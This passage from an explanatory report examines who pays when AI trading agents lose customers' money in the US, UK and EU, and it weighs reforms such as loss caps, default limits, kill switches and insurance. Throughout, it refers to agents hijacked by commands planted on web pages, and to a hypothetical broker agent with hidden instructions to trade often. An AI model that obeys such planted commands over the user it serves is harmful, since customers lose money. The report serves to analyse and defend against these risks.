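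A customer could argue that the agent belongs higher up by comparing it with *copy trading*, in which an account automatically repeats another investor's trades. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's national regulators, has long regarded copy trading as portfolio management when the firm carries out the trades without any action by the client. When approvals are off, a broker likewise executes an agent's trades without any action by the client. The broker would reply that firms offering copy trading supply the investors to copy, while this customer brought their own software. That is a good answer for a connected agent but not for one the broker supplies. A European broker that offered such an agent would therefore probably owe the full duty of suitability whenever the agent traded alone.

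ESMA (2024) said that firms using AI in services to retail clients must still meet MiFID II's requirements, including the duty to act in the client's best interest. It added that a firm's management remains responsible for the firm's decisions, whether people or AI tools make them. The statement covers AI that firms use, so it helps a customer with a broker-supplied agent much more than one who connects Claude themselves.

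How much a customer can recover for a breach depends on the country. In *Genil 48* (2013), a case about interest-rate swaps under the earlier version of the law, the EU's highest court ruled that national law determines what happens to the contract when a firm skips the required checks. The powers of complaint bodies also vary. Ireland's financial ombudsman can order a firm to pay up to €500,000, while the ombudsman of France's markets regulator can only recommend a solution.

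### Claims against the model's maker

From 9 December 2026, EU countries must apply a new Product Liability Directive, which makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they were not careless. The directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, a point on which American judges still disagree. It also lets a court presume a defect if one is likely but the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove.

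Most trading customers will get nothing from the directive, though, because it covers death, injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data, but not purely financial loss. A customer whose agent bought 180 unwanted shares would have no claim, although one whose agent wiped their family photographs might.

National law applies alongside the directive. German negligence law generally excludes purely financial loss, as English and American law do, but French law has no such general rule. A French subscriber to Claude would still normally have to sue under the contract, and Anthropic would rely on its liability cap. EU law on unfair terms could help, since a court can disregard a standard term that puts a consumer at too great a disadvantage.

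In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make negligence claims over AI easier. The directive would have let courts presume, in some cases, that a company's carelessness had caused what an AI system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive would not have created new kinds of compensation, so a German customer with a purely financial loss would have gained little from it.

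### The same loss in three places

For the earlier example of a customer with a $20,000 account and approvals turned off, the table compares what the broker would probably pay. The British and European entries are predictions, since no regulator or court appears to have decided such a case.

| Loss | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options, $9,000, connected agent | Nothing | Perhaps part, if the broker's safeguards were poor | Nothing, if the broker tested the customer's knowledge |
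| Options, $9,000, broker-supplied agent | Perhaps half to all | Probably most | Probably most |
| Misread sale, $760, connected agent | Nothing | Probably nothing | Nothing |
| Misread sale, $760, broker-supplied agent | Nothing or $760, depending on the contract | Probably $760 | Probably $760 |
| Planted purchase, $5,600, connected agent | Probably nothing | Perhaps part, if the broker ignored warning signs | Probably nothing |
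| Planted purchase, $5,600, broker-supplied agent | Perhaps half | Perhaps half or more | Perhaps half or more |

A British customer would have the best chance of recovering the same loss. When the broker supplies the agent, the law in Britain and the EU is similar. In both, an agent that trades on its own probably counts as managing the customer's money, and a clause excluding liability for every misread instruction would be hard to defend. But a British customer, wherever in the country they live, can complain for free and get a decision that binds the firm. That matters most for the misread sale, where the loss would be smaller than a lawyer's bill.

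British customers have a much smaller advantage over Americans when they use a connected agent. The Consumer Duty lets them argue, as an American could not, that the broker should have built better limits into the connection. That argument is weak if the broker offered a cap on order size and the customer ignored it, but strong if the broker switched approvals off by default and buried the warning in its terms.

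## Which reforms are proposed, and what would each change?

British regulators have begun to explain how their rules apply to AI agents. In the United States, members of Congress have asked the SEC to do the same for trading agents, but the SEC has not publicly answered.

In a letter of 23 June to SEC chairman Paul Atkins, eight Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee, led by Bill Foster and Brad Sherman, asked 13 questions, several of them about who pays (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, 2026, *Foster, Sherman Seek Regulatory Clarity on Agentic AI Trading*). They asked whether a customer's choice of an outside agent could "alter, limit, or absolve" the broker's duties, what liability AI developers bear, and when a developer must register as a broker or adviser. They also asked whether the SEC had approved agent trading in advance, whether it required safeguards such as order-size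 limits, and whether it needed new powers from Congress.

The members asked for written replies by 31 July. The personal blog post *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026) reported no public reply as of 13 August, and none appears to have come out since. The SEC may have replied privately. It may also not have replied at all, because the signers were in the minority and could not compel an answer.

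Atkins had already set out a general approach in his May speech, saying that firms are responsible for the tools they deploy and that the SEC would not dictate which models they use. The responsibility principle settles the easy case, in which a broker builds and supplies the agent. It doesn't settle the case that most worried the members, in which the broker provides the account, an AI company provides the model and the customer connects the two. The SEC's regulatory agenda, which Atkins presented in July, included no rule on trading agents, according to elmerdata.ai.

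### The rule the SEC withdrew

The members also urged the SEC to return to the issues behind its proposed rule on conflicts of interest in technology that predicts or steers investors' behaviour. The SEC had proposed the rule in July 2023 and withdrawn it in June 2025. *Regulating Algorithmic Accountability in Financial Advising*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by Wayne Wang of Berkeley's law school, explains that a broker or adviser would have had to identify every such conflict and then eliminate or neutralise it, not just tell customers about it.

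The rule proposed in 2023 would have mattered most for a broker-supplied agent with hidden instructions to trade often. Regulation Best Interest applies only when a broker makes a recommendation, and it lets the broker deal with most conflicts by disclosing them. The 2023 rule would have required the broker to remove the instruction or cancel out its effect. It would not have helped a customer whose agent misread an order or obeyed a planted command, because neither involves a conflict of interest.

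Wang objects that the proposal was far too broad. Hester Peirce, an SEC commissioner, warned that even using Excel with investors could trigger its requirements. The Investment Company Institute, which represents fund companies, put the cost at $30 billion over ten years, three times the SEC's estimate. The institute's members would have paid much of that, so it had a reason to estimate high, but complying with a definition that covers spreadsheets would be expensive by any estimate.

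Wang would rather make firms publish plain, comparable figures on how their AI's recommendations perform, and punish firms that lie. That would help customers choose between brokers. But identical agents can earn returns several percentage points apart by chance, and a table of returns would not show how often an agent misreads instructions.

### New duties for brokers and developers

More narrowly, the SEC or FINRA could declare that a broker-supplied agent makes a recommendation whenever it chooses the investment, whether or not the customer approves the trade. Neither has proposed this, though the House members asked whether agents, or the companies behind them, would have to act in the user's best interest. The declaration would settle whether the agent made a recommendation in the $9,000 options loss described earlier, which is the main doubt in that case. The agent had been told to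 "grow this steadily" and bought options that expired within days, and the customer could argue directly that this choice was careless.

Brokers would struggle to meet the care obligation for an agent that trades many times a day. Some might respond by dropping their own agents and offering only a connection to outside ones, which would leave customers with fewer rights than before. Regulators could prevent this by extending the obligation to connected agents, but then a broker would be responsible for advice it never saw, from a model it had no chance to test.

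Requiring the company that makes the model to register as an investment adviser would give it a fiduciary duty to customers with connected agents, who would gain more from this than from most other reforms. Debevoise notes that an agent that generates investment advice could already trigger registration under the Advisers Act, and a rule could specify when it does.

A company such as Anthropic could avoid registering by blocking its general-purpose model from trading. Customers who still wanted an agent could run an open-weight model on their own computers, leaving no company to register or sue. A better target might be companies that sell agents specifically for investing. An article on Mondaq about the SEC staff's statement on crypto software suggests drawing the line by discretion, since the more of it a company builds into its software, the closer the company comes to acting as a broker.

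### Who can prevent a loss most cheaply?

Economists who study law often argue that a loss should fall on whoever could have prevented it at the lowest cost. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi made the idea famous in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). It is meant to give that person or company a reason to prevent the loss, whether or not they did anything wrong.

Suppose a broker has 100,000 agent accounts. Each year attackers hijack 0.2% of them, or 200 accounts, and each hijack costs $5,000, for a total loss of $1 million, or an average of $10 per account. A system that screens agents' orders for signs of hijacking would cost the broker $300,000 a year and prevent 60% of the losses, or $600,000. The broker and its customers together would be $300,000 a year better off.

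Whether the broker buys the screen depends on how much of the loss it bears.

| Broker's share of the losses | What the screen saves the broker | Broker's result after paying for it |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $300,000 worse off |
| A quarter | $150,000 | $150,000 worse off |
| Half | $300,000 | No change |
| 90% | $540,000 | $240,000 better off |
| All | $600,000 | $300,000 better off |

The screen costs $3 per account and prevents $6 of the $10 average loss, so a broker that looks only at its own costs won't use it if customers bear more than half of the losses. Customers can't buy the screen themselves, because only the broker sees orders from every account. They could turn approvals on instead, but a customer who makes 100 trades a year and spends 15 seconds approving each would use 25 minutes. For someone who values an hour at $24, that time is worth $10, as much as the entire average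 loss.

These figures are invented, and the conclusion depends on them. The number of accounts is realistic. *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (2026) cites a July filing in which Robinhood reported nearly 100,000 agent accounts holding just over $100 million. That averages about $1,000 per account, so a typical hijack could not have cost $5,000. At $1,000 per hijack, the screen would save $120,000 and would not be worth buying even for a broker that bore every loss. It would break even at $2,500 per hijack.

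Another company may be able to prevent losses at lower cost than the broker. If ten brokers each lost $1 million a year to hijackers, and a model provider could halve those losses by spending $2 million on better training, the training would save $5 million a year. The provider has little financial reason to do this while its contracts cap what it owes each customer, although a reputation for unsafe agents would lose it business.

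Most versions of the argument leave customers with a small part of the loss, because if they bore none of it, some would let their agents read any web page and install any plug-in.

### A cap on losses from hijacked trades

Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic bank transfers, usually limits a customer's loss from theft to $50 or $500, depending on how quickly the customer reports it. Congress could extend these limits to share trades, which the rule now excludes, but no member of Congress or regulator appears to have drafted such a change.

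The limits would change the result of the planted purchase more than any other reform. The customer who lost $5,600 and complained the same day would bear $50, and the broker would pay the rest even if the customer had connected the agent. In the invented example, the broker would bear at least 90% of a typical $5,000 loss, so it would buy the screen. It would spend $300,000 on screening and up to $400,000 on the hijacks that got through. If it passed all of that on, each account would pay $7 a year, compared with an average loss of $10 now.

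The definition of "unauthorised" would also need to change, because the present one doesn't clearly cover trades by a hijacked agent. The new definition would have to include trades caused by an outsider's command, and probably exclude trades based on false news, which also misleads many investors who don't use an agent.

The main objection is that customers could fake a hijack. After an ordinary $5,000 loss, a customer could plant a command on a web page, send the agent to read it and report a hijack. Federal law makes the bank prove that a disputed transfer was authorised. A broker with a similar burden could rarely meet it for a connected agent, because the broker never sees what the agent read. If 100 customers a year made false claims of $5,000 each, the broker's costs would rise from $700,000 to $1.2 million. A rule could reduce false claims by requiring customers to hand over the agent's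 full conversation and the source of the command, but honest customers who had lost those records would go unpaid.

FINRA has proposed a more modest measure, a new delay of 10 business days for suspected fraud, according to Almazora (2026), *FINRA eyes fraud 'speed bump' rule doubling hold to 10 business days*. Almazora also reports that FINRA has seen a notable increase in account takeovers over the past year. The delay would help only if the broker suspects fraud, and it would not refund anyone. It would be more useful with a cap on customers' losses, because the broker would then be saving its own money.

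### Approvals and limits by default

Preventing large losses would be cheaper than dividing them afterwards. The House members asked whether the SEC had required or recommended limits on funding, positions and order sizes, or procedures for approving trades. *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* has a longer list, including a fixed set of permitted investments, a limit on borrowing, and human approval for orders above a certain size.

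A limit on how much an agent can put into one company would do the most to protect customers from hijackers. In the earlier example of a $5,000 hijacked purchase, a default limit of $500 per company would have cut the customer's loss from $2,500 to $250. An order-size limit alone would not have worked, because the agent could have sent ten orders of $500. Such limits also stop oversized trades that result from misread instructions, and they cost brokers little to run.

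The case for requiring a person to approve every trade is weaker. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, told a conference in June that human review is unrealistic at the speed agents trade, as Adoni (2026) reports in *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent*. People who approve dozens of orders a day soon stop reading them, and their approval may later count against them in a dispute. Requiring approval only for unusually large orders would avoid much of this.

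Robinhood told Adoni that customers can already limit the money an agent controls and disconnect it quickly. If every broker has such controls, a rule requiring them would add little. A rule setting safer defaults would matter more, because customers who never open the settings page would start with the safer choice. Some customers will still raise the limits and lose money, but the broker could then show that they had taken a specific risk, which is better evidence than a sentence about "all risk".

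### Know your agent

Banks and brokers must verify who their customers are, a duty known as "know your customer". Under a "know your agent" rule, they would also have to find out which agent was sending orders, which company ran it and what the customer had allowed it to do. Christiana Aristidou, a lawyer whom Adoni interviewed, expects identity checks and tamper-proof logs to become normal in financial markets.

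Payment companies have built tools that work this way. *Quantifying Trust* (2026), by Hua, Peng and colleagues, describes one from Mastercard called Verifiable Intent. The customer signs a set of limits with a cryptographic key, which makes later changes detectable. The agent signs the details of each purchase, and the payment network checks that they fall within the limits. If a broker used the same method, a customer could sign a limit of $200 per trade, and the broker's computers would reject an order for $2,000 of Ford shares. The British proposal for a standard mandate is based on a similar idea.

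A signed mandate would help customers even after a bad trade. Aristidou thinks the first question in many disputes will be whether anyone can reconstruct what happened. With a connected agent, a mandate would give the broker and the AI company one agreed record of the limits, so a broker that filled an order outside them could not claim ignorance.

It would do much less against hijackers, because a hijacked agent still has its valid credentials. If the customer had allowed purchases of up to $5,000, a planted order for $5,000 of an obscure share would pass every check. Brokers would also have to pay for the system, and small AI companies might struggle to obtain the credentials.

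Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, a bill in the Senate, could make identity checks more urgent. It would require certain platforms to let authorised outside agents use them "on the same terms as a user" (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). The American Fintech Council, a trade group, has written in support of the draft. The bill is mainly about shopping. If it also applied to brokers, they could no longer freely refuse an agent they thought unsafe, and customers would find it harder to argue that a broker should have kept one out.

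### Kill switches

A kill switch lets someone stop an agent immediately. Breeden said the Bank of England was considering kill switches, along with circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically when prices move too far. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety research, lists kill switches among the controls that American and European regulators already expect of firms that trade by algorithm.

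Most brokers let customers disconnect their own agents, but that helps little while the customer is asleep. A switch that the broker had a duty to use would help more. In the earlier example of a web page that hijacks 500 accounts, a loss of $2,500 each would total $1.25 million. A broker that noticed the pattern and stopped the orders after 50 accounts would limit the total to $125,000.

Stopping agents can also cause losses. A broker might stop an agent that is about to sell an option losing value by the hour, and the agent's owner would blame the broker. Blocking only purchases of the suspicious share would avoid most of that harm. A broker might still hesitate if it could face claims for stopping agents but none for letting them run, so a rule would have to protect brokers that stop agents in good faith. It would also have to cover orders already on their way to the market, because when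 Robinhood's testers disabled their agent, earlier orders stayed in force.

### Insurance and collateral

Hua and colleagues propose a system of guarantees called the Agentic Risk Standard. In their example, a user asks an agent to change $10 into Canadian dollars for a fee of $2. Both sides first sign a definition of success. An underwriter, a company that takes on risk for a price, then offers to insure the $10 for 20 cents and asks the agent's provider to put up $1 as security. The fee goes into escrow, where a neutral party holds it until someone has checked the result. If the agent fails in a way the policy covers, the provider can lose its $1 and the underwriter compensates the user up to an agreed limit. A user who turns down the insurance must sign a statement accepting the whole risk.

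One simulation tested the insurance on 5,000 jobs with an average failure rate of 15%. When the underwriter charged only enough to cover its expected losses, 45% of users bought insurance and users' total losses fell by 61%, but the underwriter lost money. At double that price, it stayed solvent, but only 13% of users bought insurance and users' total losses fell by 24%. The underwriter did far worse if it failed to recognise risky jobs, because it then charged too little for them and attracted more of them.

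The 15% failure rate was an assumption, and no broker could sell an agent that failed so often. But the simulation does show a practical problem, since an insurer has to know how often agents fail. Hua and colleagues say that pricing the risk is harder than moving the money. In the earlier example of 100,000 accounts, hijacks cost $10 per account a year, so an insurer would have to charge somewhat more than that. An insurer that didn't know the hijack rate could easily charge $5 or $50.

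Insurance also needs a definition of failure that someone can check afterwards. If a customer says "Sell 10 shares" and the agent sells 200, the error is easy to verify and a policy could cover it. It is harder to verify whether an agent failed to follow "Grow this steadily", and an insurer that covered every loss under that instruction would be reimbursing ordinary investment losses.

Legislators could make insurance compulsory, as most American states do for drivers. That would keep the insurance market from shrinking to the riskiest users, and it would help customers whose agent came from a small company with no money. The provider's security deposit is harder to make compulsory. In the simulation, Hua and colleagues assumed that the more providers had to deposit, the less willing they would be to take a job, and a company that charges $20 a month is unlikely to deposit thousands of dollars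 for each user.

In *The Agent Economy*, Xu (2026) suggests that agents could instead put up a reputation score recorded on a blockchain and lose it if they failed. The threat of losing it might make providers more careful, but it would not compensate customers for their losses.

### A safe harbour

A safe harbour protects a firm from penalties or claims if it meets a published standard. The SEC staff's April statement on crypto software is a limited example. A similar standard for trading agents might require default limits, full logs and an order screen. A broker that complied would not owe customers for losses from hijacks that these safeguards failed to stop.

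For a broker-supplied agent, this could be a fair exchange. The broker doesn't know what it will owe if a customer sues, and might be glad to spend $300,000 on a screen to remove that doubt. Customers would still bear the remaining $400,000 of losses, but that is less than half of what the hijackers took before. A safe harbour would do little for connected agents, because a broker that already owes customers almost nothing has no reason to pay for protection. For those agents, it would make sense only alongside a reform that created some liability, such as the loss cap.

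Standards also go out of date. A broker that met this year's standards would have no legal reason to buy a better screening tool next year. Atkins has said the SEC will not "cement today's technology as the standard for tomorrow", and a detailed list of safeguards would come close to doing that. Regulators could revise the list every year, or protect a broker only if it refunded a fixed part of each loss.

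### The case for changing nothing

The amounts at stake are still small. Robinhood's agent accounts held a little over $250 million in October, and if hijackers took 0.2% of that in a year, customers would lose $500,000. A new federal rule could easily cost the industry more than that. The products also change every few months, so a rule that took two years to write might describe software that is no longer in use.

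Supporters of this view add that existing law already covers most cases. Sophie Gerber, who runs TRAction, an Australian company that helps firms report trades to regulators, told Adoni that people who give an agent permission to trade are responsible for it "as though you did it yourself." A broker that lies about its agent, ignores signs of fraud or recommends unsuitable trades is already breaking the rules.

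Atkins cites a precedent for waiting to write rules. When electronic trading systems spread in the 1990s, SEC staff spent several years issuing letters that told individual companies they would not face enforcement. The SEC then wrote a rule designed for those systems. FINRA seems to be taking a similar approach, since Ruppert has invited firms to describe how they use agents so that it can write better guidance.

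The comparison favours waiting only if regulators use the time to answer questions. Companies learned where they stood from the 1990s letters, but the House members' questions about agents have had no public answer. Meanwhile, brokers' lawyers are deciding who pays by writing the terms that customers accept. elmerdata.ai argues that treating the agent as a third-party tool, for which the broker has no responsibility, could become normal practice before anyone proposes a rule.

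Competition between brokers might protect customers without any new rule, but only if customers could tell which brokers' agents were safest, and at present they can't. No broker or regulator has published a hijack rate, so the one in the example above is invented. A duty to report agents' errors and hijacks would cost far less than most of the other reforms, and insurers would need the same figures to set premiums. Warner's second bill, the Secure AI Development Act, would create a voluntary system for reporting AI safety incidents.
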